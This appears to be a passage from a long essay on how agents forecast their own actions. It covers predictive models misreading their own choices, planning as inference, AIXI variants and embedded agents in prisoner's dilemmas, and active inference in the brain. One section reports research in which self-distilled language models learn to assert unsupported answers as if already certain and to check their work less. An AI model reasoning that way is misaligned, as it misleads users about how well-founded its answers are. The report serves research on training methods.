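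Something similar can happen when a language model writes. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical model that isn't sure who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The guess then becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the next words. In its training data, people who named an author usually knew who it was, so the model treats its own guess as evidence and continues as if Maxwell were the author. Ortega and colleagues expect this effect to be small when the rest of the text already makes the answer clear.

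The proposed remedy is a kind of training called counterfactual teaching. The model predicts the expert's choice and then makes its own. The expert reveals what he would have chosen, and the training corrects the model's prediction accordingly. The sequence continues from the model's own choice, so the model learns how little evidence that choice gives about the hidden facts. This requires an expert who knows those facts and is available during training. Recordings can't replace him, because once the model departs from the recorded choice, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next.

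### A player who expects to play badly

Unlike the prize-or-frog model, which misreads its past, the model that Douglas and colleagues describe misjudges its future. In their three-card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds pay 1. If the first card is a heart, the game pays 1 with probability one half, whatever the player does later. Anything else pays 0. The best strategy is to play three diamonds.

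Suppose a model learns from players who choose every card at random. After an opening diamond, such a player wins only by playing two more, which has a probability of 1/4. After an opening heart, the probability is 1/2. The engineer now asks the model for the moves of a winner, by conditioning on success:

P(diamond first | win) = (1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/3

So the model opens with a heart two times out of three, which is how often winning random players did. If it opened with a diamond, it would then predict a winner's next move, which could only be another diamond, so it would win every time. It opens with a diamond less often because it predicts poor later moves that it would not make.

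In *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, Karwowski and Douglas (2025) explain that the model estimates which card is likely to lead to a win if the later cards are chosen as in the recordings, when it should assume that it will choose them itself. A larger model or more recordings wouldn't help, because the estimates are already correct for later play like that in the recordings.

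The model here seems to lack accurate self-prediction. Suppose it learns that it always follows one diamond with two more. It will then estimate its chance of winning as 1 after a diamond and 1/2 after a heart. If it still chooses cards in proportion to those chances, it will open with a diamond only two times out of three and win five games out of six. To win every game, it must always pick the better card. Karwowski and Douglas therefore distinguish a coherent policy, whose present choices correctly account for its later ones, from an optimal one. The remaining gap concerns how firmly the agent pursues its goal, and the reductionist already accepts that agents have goals.

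### Retraining on its own games

A model can learn what it would do later by training on games it has played. Suppose the engineer lets the conditioned model play, retrains it on those games, conditions on winning again, and so on. The three-card game then develops like this:

| Rounds of conditioning | Opens with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random players) | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
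| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

After the first round, the model opens with a diamond less often, but it wins more often because it now plays well after opening with one. From then on, an opening diamond always leads to a win in the training games, so each round doubles the odds that the model opens with one. Karwowski and Douglas prove that the average return never falls from one round to the next. Douglas and colleagues had already proved that the process approaches an optimal policy if every action starts with a probability above 0. An action that starts at 0, such as Phil's retirement, stays there.

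Douglas and colleagues used other games in their experiments. In one, a player opens a padlock by setting 15 switches to a secret code. Ten of the correct settings stay the same in every game and the other five change at random. A small transformer, the type of network behind language models, learned from experts who knew the whole code. It could learn the ten fixed settings but only guess the rest. Since the experts never got a switch wrong, the transformer also learned to expect the lock to open once it had made its guesses.

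The researchers then retrained the model on its own attempts, with the failures labelled as failures. Their measure of delusion, which compares the model's forecast that the lock will open with the true probability, fell from 1.39 to 0.18, so the model's expectations about its guesses became much more accurate. It found the code in only slightly more games, 17.1 per cent compared with 16.3 before, but a random code leaves little room for better guessing.

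The other game was tic-tac-toe against an opponent who moved at random. The model was a Decision Transformer, which takes a target result as part of its input sequence and predicts moves that fit it. It first trained on all 255,168 possible games. With a win counting 1 and a draw 0.5, it scored 0.71 when it went first and was told to win. Two rounds of retraining on its own games raised this to 0.82 and then 0.83. Its score when it went second rose from 0.62 to 0.68. But the researchers' measure of incoherence when the model went first fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. This doesn't refute their theorem, which guarantees only that incoherence disappears in the long run. Still, the experiment is stronger evidence that retraining improves play than that it does so by removing incoherence.

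Karwowski and Douglas later tested the connection on 140 small, randomly generated decision problems, where they could calculate everything exactly. Return and coherence rose together over four rounds of retraining, and the correlation within each problem averaged 0.98. They haven't yet tested it on neural networks.

Ortega and colleagues warn that retraining can also make a model worse. If a language model's output ends up on the web and a later version is trained on it, the later version will only confirm the earlier one's errors. The padlock model improved because the lock responded to its attempts, but text about Maxwell gets no such response unless somebody checks who wrote the paper.

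An agent can also predict itself accurately and still play badly. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) studies agents whose forecasts determine their actions, which then become their next training data. It calls a stable point of this loop a predictive equilibrium. In the three-card game, a model that always opened with a heart would predict its own opening perfectly, but its games would give it no evidence of what diamonds are worth.

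### Ten paths or one

In computer science, choosing actions by assuming success and working backwards is an old idea called planning as inference. On Ratoff's theory, Ruth plans in a similar way.

Suppose she can take two routes to the conference. Route A always gets her there, but by one of ten equally likely paths, depending on the traffic. Route B has a single path that gets her there half the time. If she starts out thinking she is equally likely to take either route, each successful path along A has a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, while the one along B has 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If she explains her arrival by the single most probable path, she will therefore infer that she took B, even though A is the more reliable route.

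She can correct this by adding up the paths, which gives 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B. But she shouldn't average over her own later choices. Suppose another route leads to a river with two bridges, one of which is closed each day at random, and she will see which one before she has to choose. That route always works. If she averages over her choice of bridge as she does over the traffic, the route seems to work only half the time, and she will prefer one with a 60 per cent chance. This is the three-card mistake, and she would also make it if she fixed every turn in advance. She should instead take the best bridge for each kind of day and then average over the days.

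In *What type of inference is planning?*, Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) prove that this mixture is a distinct kind of inference. None of the standard kinds matches it exactly when actions have uncertain results. Each kind maximises a total made up of the same first term, which covers the rewards and the laws of the environment, and an entropy term that varies. For each step, ordinary inference uses

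H(next state, action | state)

while planning uses

H(next state | action, state)

Ordinary inference and planning differ by H(action | state), the agent's uncertainty about its own next action. Ordinary inference scores a plan higher for this uncertainty, as if it were good that many of the agent's later moves would work. Planning scores a plan higher only for uncertainty about how the world might go.

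In the three-card game, an opening heart wins half the time, which counts as log₂ 0.5 = −1 bit. Both later cards can then be anything, so ordinary inference adds 2 bits for the agent's freedom, for a total of 1. An opening diamond is certain to win if the right cards follow, but it leaves no freedom, so it scores 0. The difference of one bit is a factor of two, which is why the model preferred hearts two to one. Without the bits for freedom, the heart would score −1 and the model would prefer the diamond.

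This counts against the idea that an agent needs only one kind of uncertainty. All the probabilities obey the same axioms, but the calculation has to treat uncertainty about the agent's own actions differently from other uncertainty. A reductionist can store everything in one table if she also marks which entries are actions. In the prize-or-frog problem, that mark only stopped the model from learning something false. Here it also determines which entries the agent may choose and which it must average over.

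Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues compared the kinds of inference on 5,000 small artificial problems. When the results of actions were very unpredictable, even an approximate version of planning inference did best. When results were nearly certain, exact versions of the older methods did better than the approximation, as expected, because some of them are equivalent to planning when the world is fully predictable. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly finds that agents that condition on a desired result change their behavior only gradually as a little chance is added to a predictable world.

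They also built a problem in which an agent could give up some reward to reduce its need to react to events. The agent that used planning inference didn't do this, and earned the full reward of 1. The other agent planned as though it had to fix all its actions in advance, so it gave up the reward and earned only 0.33. It could have reacted perfectly well, since it made a new plan at every step, but it failed to predict that it would be able to.

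Assuming success can also make an agent misjudge its luck. A gambler who assumes she has won will infer that the ball landed on her number. Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, show that ordinary inference similarly relies on favourable events that the agent's policy can't bring about. They add the planning correction to active inference, a theory that treats acting as a form of inference. In three simulated grid worlds, agents with the correction did better than agents without it.

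### Teachers who have seen the answer

A problem similar to the prize-or-frog problem has become a practical concern in training language models. In self-distillation, one copy of a model acts as the teacher and sees the solution to a problem, while another copy learns to imitate it without seeing the solution. The teacher corresponds to the expert who knows where the prize is.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, trained a model on 800 of its own correct answers to maths problems, written with the solution in view. Its score on a 2024 competition exam fell from 55 to 20 per cent. It scored 51 per cent when trained instead on 800 correct answers written without the solution. In a separate comparison, answers written without the solution contained about 180 words such as "wait" and "maybe", while those written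 with it contained about nine. Training on answers written with the solution in view had taught the model to write as if it didn't need to check its work, and it checked less.

This also happens when the student trains on its own attempts instead of imitating finished answers. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DAPD*, studied training in which a teacher that can see the solution supplies the target probability of each next word in the student's attempts. During this training, cases in which the student asserted an unsupported answer and argued as if it already knew it rose from 13 to 37 per 10,000. When Wu and colleagues also showed the student's side a full answer during training, so that neither side had an advantage, such claims late in training fell by 45 per cent.

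The effect of training an agent on its own actions therefore depends on whether the feedback comes from what those actions achieve or from someone who knows more than the agent. When Kim and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning, which only scored the model's attempts, its score on the exam rose from 54.7 to 56.0 per cent.

*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that, under a common training objective, the best possible student matches the teacher's behavior averaged over everything the student can't see. In the boxes example, that student would open each box half the time.

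*PAST* (2026) gives an example that has more to do with commitment. A student model has to write a string of either all zeros or all ones. If it chooses each digit at random, it gets a string of ten right once in 512 attempts on average. A teacher sees the last digit of the student's finished attempt and recommends that digit at every position. The teacher always succeeds, but the student learns nothing, because the digits it has written so far don't help it predict the last one.

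The student needs to choose a digit arbitrarily and stick to it. Its first action should therefore guide the later ones as a decision to keep to, not as evidence about the world. It doesn't need a separate store for this, since the first digit is already in the text it has written. But that digit serves some of the functions of an intention, and a reductionist who trained the model to ignore everything it had written would lose those functions too.

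### A first inclination

So far, marking an action as self-caused has meant ignoring what caused it, but an agent sometimes does better by examining the cause. Suppose a trickster can detect which of two boxes the agent is first inclined to open, and nine times out of ten he puts a frog in that box and the prize in the other. If the agent treats its pick as an intervention and ignores its inclination, it will give each box a 0.5 chance of holding the prize. It will then see no reason to go against its inclination, and if it follows it, it will find the prize only one time in ten.

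In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) describe agents that take their initially intended action into account before they decide. Such an agent would notice its inclination towards box 1 and treat it as evidence about where the frog is. It would then intervene by opening box 2, and find the prize nine times out of ten. It would not go back and forth like the traveller on the train to Damascus, because the trickster responds only to the first inclination, so the evidence stays the same when the agent changes its mind.

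Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, argue that an agent learning from its own experience doesn't need special rules for intervening. Once an agent has conditioned on all the causes of its action, conditioning on the action gives the same answer as intervening. They think an agent learning from its own experience always meets this requirement, because it is aware of why it acts. For example, an injured hockey player shoots less often and is less likely to score when he does. A coach who sees the shots and goals but doesn't know about the injury may misjudge how much a shot helps. The player knows about his injury and can take it into account.

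That is true of many simple programs, whose designers can list every input to a choice. It is less plausible for people or large neural networks. The traveller who misjudged how far she was leaning towards Damascus didn't meet the requirement. A model trained on an expert's recordings is in the coach's position anyway.

For the trickster's boxes, both approaches lead to the same design. The agent can use plain conditioning, as long as it also conditions on its inclination. This inclination isn't an intention in Bratman's sense, because it doesn't settle what the agent will do, and the agent is about to act against it. It isn't a forecast either, because just before the agent opens box 2, its record of its inclination must still point to box 1, while its act credence for box 2 is close to 1.

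## A universal predictor that includes itself in the world

A model that has learned from an expert's recordings can go wrong because it misunderstands why it acts. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, avoids this mistake because it treats its actions as inputs that enter the world from outside and never considers why it acts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating him.

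AIXI considers every program that could turn its actions into percepts, where a percept is an observation together with a reward. Shorter programs get more weight. A 20-bit program has a weight of 2⁻²⁰, about a thousandth that of a 10-bit program. After each percept, AIXI shifts weight towards the programs that predicted it well. It then picks the action that leads to the most reward on average, over all the ways the future might go. No computer could do this exactly, but theorists use AIXI as a standard for what a perfect learner would do.

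Like Phil's trees, AIXI contains no act credences, but some later designs add them. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, keeps a second set of hypotheses, about its own policy. Joint AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter study, treats its actions and percepts as a single sequence and looks for programs that would generate the whole sequence. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) also use a single sequence, but they choose the set of hypotheses so that it can include the agent itself.

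### Percepts given actions, or both together

Let h be the history so far, a the next action and e the percept that follows it. AIXI's forecast is a distribution over percepts given actions:

ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) · ν(e | h, a)

The sum runs over the candidate environments ν, and w(ν | h) is the weight of each one after the history h. These weights depend on how well each environment predicted the percepts. The agent's actions never count as evidence for or against an environment.

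A joint forecast covers the action as well:

ρ(a, e | h) = ρ(a | h) · ρ(e | h, a)

The first factor is an act credence, which Meulemans and colleagues call the self-model. The second factor looks like AIXI's forecast but uses different weights:

ρ(e | h, a) = Σ w(λ | h, a) · λ(e | h, a)

Each λ is a candidate universe that includes both the agent and its surroundings. The action a now appears in the weight, so when the agent acts, it becomes more confident in the universes where it was likely to take that action.

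If there are two actions and two percepts, AIXI's forecast consists of two rows of two numbers, and each row adds up to 1. The joint forecast has four numbers that add up to 1. One can calculate the probability of each action and both rows from these four numbers, except that the row for an action with probability 0 is undefined.

### A prisoner's dilemma against a copy

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without seeing what the other does. In the version that Meulemans and colleagues use, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

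Suppose an agent thinks two universes are equally likely. In the first, it and its opponent each cooperate with probability 0.9, and in the second, each cooperates with probability 0.1. Within each universe, the two choices are independent. If the agent forecasts as AIXI does, it will still consider the universes equally likely whatever it chooses, so it expects its opponent to cooperate with probability 0.5. Cooperating is then worth 1 and defecting 2, so it defects.

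An agent with a joint forecast treats its choice as evidence. If it cooperates, the weight of the first universe rises to 0.9, and the probability that its opponent cooperates is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it defects, that probability is 0.18. So

EU(cooperate) = 0.82 × 2 = 1.64

EU(defect) = 0.18 × 3 + 0.82 × 1 = 1.36

and it cooperates. If it were certain that its opponent was an exact copy running the same deterministic program, the figures would be 2 and 1. Causal decision theory recommends defecting even against a copy, because defecting pays 1 more whatever the copy does. But two copies that follow this advice get 1 each, while two that treat their choices as evidence get 2 each.

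An agent that favours short programs has some reason to expect opponents like itself. If it takes 100 bits to describe one player, it takes about 200 to describe two different players, but only slightly more than 100 to describe a player and its copy. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents' beliefs about themselves are always linked to some extent to their beliefs about the rest of the world.

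However, an agent doesn't have to predict itself to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues show that an agent with AIXI's kind of forecast will also cooperate if it gives enough weight to an environment that copies its moves. This agent would wrongly believe that its choice causes its opponent to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues consider a large weight on this environment harder to justify. That is doubtful, because copying is about as short a rule as there could be, and Wyeth and Hutter use it as their example of the simplest possible environment. So the clearest advantage of the joint forecast is that the agent cooperates because of a true belief.

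### Learning that the opponent is a copy

Meulemans and colleagues also study copies that don't know they are copies. The two agents play the game repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Each starts with some credence that its opponent is a copy, and the rest of its credence is that the opponent's policy came independently from the same pool as its own.

If its opponent is a copy, an agent gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. If the opponent is independent, the agent gets 1 less by cooperating than by defecting, whichever move the opponent makes. The agent therefore cooperates if it is more than 50 per cent confident that it faces a copy.

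Suppose it starts at 10 per cent. It defects, and so does its copy. But each time their moves match, the agent becomes more confident that its opponent is a copy. If 5 per cent of the policies in the pool always defect, and half of the others that are still defecting stop in each round, this happens:

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | Confidence that the opponent is a copy | Forecast that it will itself defect next | What it does |
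|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.53 | defects |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.55 | defects |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.59 | defects |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.65 | defects |
| 4 | 0.504 | 0.73 | cooperates |

Both agents cooperate in the fifth round. Few independent opponents would have switched in exactly that round, so each agent's confidence jumps to 0.79, and both keep cooperating. If 20 per cent of the policies in the pool always defected, mutual defection would never raise the agents' confidence above 0.36, and they would defect forever.

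### When the true world is among the hypotheses

In ordinary game theory, players are in a Nash equilibrium if none of them could do better by changing policy while the others keep theirs. Mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played once is not a Nash equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues define a *subjective embedded equilibrium* as one in which each agent's policy is the best one according to its own forecast, and that forecast matches what actually happens. The forecast may treat the agent's own actions as evidence about the other players.

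They prove that in endlessly repeated games where everyone sees every move, their agents eventually come as close as you like to such an equilibrium. If all the agents have the same forecast, their behavior also approaches that of a stricter *embedded equilibrium*, in which the agents agree about what a departure from their policies would indicate. Neither result guarantees cooperation, since agents that defect forever can also be in equilibrium.

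The proof assumes that the true universe is among each agent's hypotheses, which is hard to arrange because the true universe contains the agent. AIXI considers only computable universes, and a universe containing AIXI isn't one of them because AIXI's policy isn't computable. If a designer adds a universe containing the agent's policy to its hypotheses, the agent's expectations change. Its best policy may then change too, and the hypotheses may not include a universe containing the new policy.

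Meulemans and colleagues get around this with an imaginary oracle that answers questions about the predictions of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. They prove that a consistent set of answers exists. But all the agents must share the same oracle, and no real computer could implement one. Meulemans and colleagues expect practical versions of their agents to violate the assumption, and they leave open how much of the benefit would remain.

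The proof also assumes that the agent never gives any of its actions a probability of 0, which seems to support the reductive view. Meulemans and colleagues argue that several actions are possible for an agent because it doesn't know which universe it is in or which policy it is running, even if only one future is physically possible. Their argument is very close to the first step of the reductive objection.

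But the uncertainty doesn't give the agent a sensible comparison of its options. Suppose that after many rounds of cooperation its credence that it will defect is 0.001. If 0.0009 of this comes from universes where both players defect and 0.0001 from universes where only the agent does, defecting is worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2, so the agent keeps cooperating, which is worth 2. If the two figures are swapped, defecting is worth 2.8 and the agent defects. Its credence that it will defect is 0.001 in both cases, but its beliefs about whether the other player also defects if it does are different, and it gets no evidence about that while it keeps cooperating.

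Meulemans and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for agents that also have to learn what is rewarding. For any fixed policies, however bad, there are beliefs that make them a subjective embedded equilibrium. For example, an agent might believe that any break with its habits would show that it lives in a terrible universe. It would then never break them and never learn whether the belief is true, just as the five-and-ten program never learns what the $10 is worth. Random exploration could correct the belief, but it carries the usual risk of doing something irreversible.

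### What joint AIXI may fail to learn

Joint AIXI doesn't meet the first assumption, because it looks for programs that generate its actions but chooses those actions by a calculation that none of the programs can carry out. Wyeth and Hutter found it hard to guarantee anything about these actions, so they treated them as if an adversary had picked them.

Wyeth and Hutter tested joint AIXI's predictor on the copying environment, where each percept repeats the last action. AIXI learns this rule easily, but they show that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never becomes permanently confident that the next percept will be a copy. The probability it gives to the whole run of percepts, given the actions, falls towards 0, while AIXI's never falls below some fixed positive number.

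The actions can do this because a joint hypothesis has to predict them too. In AIXI, the copying rule keeps its weight as long as the percepts are copies, but in joint AIXI, a program containing that rule loses weight whenever it predicts the actions badly. The harmful sequences must be ones that no program can produce, because otherwise some program would generate both the actions and the copies, and the predictor would learn it.

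A partial remedy is to normalise the predictor's probabilities for the next symbol by dividing each one by their total. They can add up to less than 1 because some programs stop, or run forever without printing anything more. If the predictor gives 0.60 to a copy and 0.02 to the other percept, the normalised figures are about 0.97 and 0.03. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the normalised predictor learns any deterministic environment, whatever the actions are, as long as the percepts keep coming.

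Copying is deterministic, so the normalised predictor learns it even from sequences where the original predictor fails to. The original predictor's lasting uncertainty is therefore almost entirely about whether there will be another percept, rather than which one it will be, so the failure is less serious than it sounds. It is an open question whether normalising also helps when the environment involves chance.

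Wyeth and Hutter note that, in practice, joint AIXI would choose its own actions and might never produce one of the harmful sequences. They don't know whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable environments. So they have shown a weakness in the predictor, but not that this weakness would ever affect the agent.

### Where the choice is made

Each of these designs chooses its next action by maximising expected reward, but they differ in what they do with their forecasts of their own actions. Meulemans and colleagues describe one type of embedded agent that plans its whole future and another that plans only a fixed number of steps ahead (for example, one step).

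| Design | Forecasts its own actions? | Treats its actions as evidence about the world? | Uses the self-forecast to choose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | No | No | No |
| Self-AIXI | Yes, separately | No | Yes, for actions after the next one |
| Joint AIXI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Embedded agent, full planning | Yes | Yes | No |
| Embedded agent, one-step planning | Yes | Yes | Yes, for actions after the next one |

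These agents choose actions by their expected value, whereas a sequence model that carries out its own predictions draws each action from its forecast. In the fifth round of the repeated game, the agent predicts from its past actions, with probability 0.73, that it will defect. It then cooperates because cooperating is worth 1.28 and defecting 1.27. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the self-model approaches the agent's actual policy in the long run, provided the true universe is among its hypotheses. This happens only because the self-model learns from the agent's choices.

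These theorists define the maximising step as a process that takes in the history, returns an action and leaves no separate state behind. In the next round, the agent calculates again from a history that now includes that action. So the reductionist is right that an agent can, at least in theory, do without a store of intentions. But her account of deciding doesn't fit these agents, because the calculation, not a change in belief, selects the action, and they become certain of the action as a result.

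These agents can do without stored plans partly because, unlike Bratman's planners, they have unlimited time and computing power. Even so, joint AIXI seems to lose something without them. Wyeth and Hutter call its decision rule somewhat short-sighted, because it plans ahead without treating its intended future decisions as evidence. Suppose joint AIXI plans to work on Saturday, and a copy of it is about to announce the copy's own plans for Saturday. Joint AIXI should expect the copy to say that it will work. But it predicts the announcement using only its past actions and its current one. To use its plan as evidence, it would need to represent the plan as something it had settled on.

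Self-AIXI has a different weakness because it evaluates each possible next action by assuming it will then behave as its self-model predicts. In the three-card game, the best strategy is to play three diamonds. But if Self-AIXI expected to play its later cards at random, it would always open with a heart, so it would never see how well it plays after a diamond. Planning all three cards would solve this game, but for any fixed number of planning steps, a longer game could cause the same problem.

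Catt and colleagues showed that Self-AIXI eventually chooses as well as AIXI if, roughly speaking, its self-model doesn't become much worse after unusual actions. They conjectured that this would hold for all reasonable sets of hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues disprove the conjecture. For some choices of the programming language that defines which programs are short, Self-AIXI never reaches the best policy, even though the true universe is among its hypotheses. The guarantee holds again if the agent plans further ahead as time goes on.

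### What each model has to remember

Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, compare three kinds of model. An environment model predicts observations from actions, an agent model predicts actions from observations, and a joint model predicts the combined sequence of actions and observations. For each, they ask how much of the past a perfect predictor must store. Two histories count as the same state if they lead to the same predictions.

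Their main example amounts to a hidden coin that an agent can toss again or leave alone. After either action, the agent gets an unreliable reading of which side is up. Suppose a fifth of the readings are wrong. After one reading of heads, the probability of heads is 0.8. If the agent leaves the coin alone and keeps reading heads, the probability rises to 0.94 after the second reading, 0.985 after the third and 0.996 after the fourth. An environment model has to handle any number of readings, so it needs infinitely many states.

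The agent in the example tosses the coin, leaves it alone once or twice, and then tosses it again. An agent model only has to track where the agent is in this routine, so three states are enough. A joint model has to track both the routine and the coin, but only in combinations that occur. Baltieri and colleagues find that it needs just five states.

One can also build an environment model that covers only what this agent actually does. It needs the same five states and a sixth for actions the agent never takes. Given a case where the agent leaves the coin alone a third time, the model enters the sixth state and makes no prediction. An agent with only this model could forecast its routine perfectly but couldn't work out whether another reading would be worth having. Compact models like this save memory by leaving out the predictions an agent needs to compare its options. This is why Meulemans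 and colleagues' agents must give some probability to every action, including ones they will never take.

The routine also suggests where such a system might hold an intention. Part of the agent's memory records whether it is about to toss the coin or leave it alone. The joint model must contain the same information to predict the next action. But as with the delivery robot's random number generator and its self-model, only changing the record in memory would alter what the agent does.

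## A brain that moves by predicting movement

An agent such as Self-AIXI picks an action for its expected reward, and its self-model then learns to predict such choices. In active inference, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of the brain, the prediction comes first, and a person's arm moves because her brain predicts that it is moving. If this is right, people may already be close to the agents that reductionists describe. Ratoff mentions a theory of this kind in support of his own.

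### Reaching for a cup

Nora's hand is in her lap, and she reaches for a cup on her desk. On a more traditional account, her brain works out which muscles to contract and sends them commands. Adams, Shipp and Friston (2012), in *Predictions not commands*, proposed that her motor cortex sends predictions instead. Parr, Ramstead and Friston (2025), in *Priors and proprioceptive predictions*, describe how this could work:

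1. Nora's motor cortex predicts the signals that her arm muscles would send if she were reaching. These proprioceptive signals carry information about how long each muscle is and how fast its length is changing.
2. The prediction travels down to her spinal cord, where it meets the actual signals from an arm that isn't moving.
3. The actual signals excite the motor neurons there and the prediction inhibits them, so the neurons respond to the difference between the two, the prediction error.
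4. The neurons make the muscles contract until the actual signals match the prediction.

The prediction keeps changing along the path of the reach, and the arm follows it until the hand arrives at the cup. The last two steps are an ordinary reflex, like the one a doctor tests by tapping a knee, so the brain never has to work out the muscle forces.

Parr and colleagues find some anatomical support for this. The primary motor cortex has few cells in the layer where other areas of the cortex seem to receive prediction errors from below. One would expect this if reflexes remove most of the errors before they reach the motor cortex.

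The anatomy also fits a plainer description, in which the predicted state is the set point of a feedback loop. Parr and colleagues treat the two as equivalent. A thermostat set to 20 degrees in a room at 15 also acts to remove the difference, but nobody thinks it believes that the room is at 20. The anatomy therefore doesn't settle whether Nora's signal is a belief, which depends on whether the signal behaves like one.

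### Turning down the evidence

*The Anatomy of Inference* (2018) points out that there are two ways to get rid of a prediction error. Nora can move her arm, or her brain can revise the prediction. Her senses correctly indicate that her hand is in her lap. If her brain accepted this evidence, it would stop predicting a reach and she would sit still.

Which of these happens depends on precision, the weight the brain gives a signal based on how reliable it takes the signal to be. Suppose the brain predicts that her hand is 30 cm forward of her lap and her senses put it at 0. If the prediction has nine times the weight of the senses, the combined estimate is 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27 cm, and the error in her spinal cord pulls the arm forward. If the weights are reversed, the estimate is 3 cm and there is little error to pull the arm. The handshake robot had a single parameter that did much the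 same thing.

Brown, Adams and colleagues (2013), in *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions*, simulated this with a model of someone pressing on her own skin. As the model came to predict that it would generate a force, it lowered the precision it assigned to its senses. A large reduction allowed the predicted movement to occur, but with a much smaller one the movement shrank or failed, because the model inferred with high confidence that nothing was happening. Brown and colleagues compare this failure to athletes who "choke" when they pay attention to a movement they have practised thousands of times.

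People do seem to become less sensitive when they move. They can't easily tickle themselves, and when they try to reproduce a force on their own skin, they press too hard. An older explanation is that the brain subtracts the sensations it expects its own movement to cause. But Brown and colleagues point out that people also become less sensitive to touches from an experimenter, up to 400 milliseconds before they start to move. The brain couldn't have predicted those touches from the movement. This is good evidence that precision falls around the time of a movement, though it doesn't show that a prediction causes the movement.

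Nora's prediction about her arm is useful only because it persists despite evidence against it for long enough to come true. A forecast of rain would be worthless if she had to ignore the sky to keep making it. When her prediction about her arm doesn't match the arm's position, her arm moves to match it, so the prediction is an intention by the test of direction of fit, even if the brain uses the same kind of signal for its beliefs.

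### Choosing between two cups

Before she reaches, Nora may have to choose what to reach for. Active inference handles this with a probability for each plan. (Its proponents say "policy", but they usually mean a sequence of actions, not a rule for every situation.) The probability falls as the plan's expected free energy, G, rises:

P(plan) = e^(−G(plan)) / Σ e^(−G)

The sum runs over all the plans. Expected free energy has a preference term and an information term:

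G(plan) = −Σ Q(o | plan) · ln P(o) − expected information gain

Q(o | plan) is how likely Nora thinks the outcome o is if she follows the plan. P(o) is the probability her preferences assign to o. *Hierarchical Active Inference* (2018) explains that the value of an outcome corresponds to the logarithm of P(o), so the theory has no separate scale of utility. The information gain is how much, on average, the outcome should reduce her uncertainty about the world.

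Suppose there are two cups on the desk. Nora's contains lukewarm coffee. The other has a lid, and she thinks it is equally likely to be full of hot coffee or empty. Her preferences are 0.6 for hot coffee, 0.3 for lukewarm coffee and 0.1 for an empty cup.

| | Her own cup | The covered cup |
|---|---|---|
| Preference term | −ln 0.3 = 1.20 | −(0.5 ln 0.6 + 0.5 ln 0.1) = 1.41 |
| Expected information gain | 0 | ln 2 = 0.69 |
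| Expected free energy | 1.20 | 0.71 |
| Probability of the plan | 0.38 | 0.62 |

She would favour her own cup by 0.55 to 0.45 if only her preferences counted. She favours the covered cup instead because picking it up will show her whether it is full.

If she already knew it was empty, she would still reach for it a quarter of the time (0.1 / 0.4). Modellers can make her more decisive by multiplying every G by the same number. If that number is 4, she reaches for the empty cup about once in 80 times. Parr and colleagues suggest that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, control this kind of confidence, and that people with Parkinson's disease may move less because they have lost some of it.

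The figure of 0.62 is easier to understand as Nora's leaning towards the covered cup, like the traveller's probability of going to Damascus, than as her credence that she will reach for it. A reductionist will prefer the credence reading, and the theory does describe choosing as inferring which plan is most likely. But the figure would be the same even if Nora had drunk from her own cup on each of the last 40 mornings with a covered cup beside it. A modeller can add a term for habit, but the other two terms will still depend on what Nora likes and what she wants to find out.

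The formula also needs separate probabilities for what she expects and what she prefers. *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution* (2020) considers an agent that plans by inference in a naive way, picking a goal according to how desirable it is and then inferring the action that leads there. Planning this way, Nora would pick hot coffee with probability 0.6 and an empty cup with probability 0.1. She could get either by reaching for the covered cup, so she would reach for it 70 per cent of the time, even if there were only a 1 per cent chance that it was full. With expected free energy, she would reach for it 26 per cent of the time in that case.

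*Embodied Decisions and the Predictive Brain* (Burr, 2017) describes an experiment in which monkeys saw two possible targets for a reach and waited for a cue that showed which was correct. While they waited, cells in the premotor cortex, an area that helps to prepare movements, represented both directions at once. After the cue, activity for the correct reach increased and activity for the other faded. This looks like explicit uncertainty about one's own action, stored in the system that will carry it out, but because the cue determined the correct reach, the monkeys were waiting for a fact about the world, as Phil was when he commissioned his poll.

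### Removed or renamed

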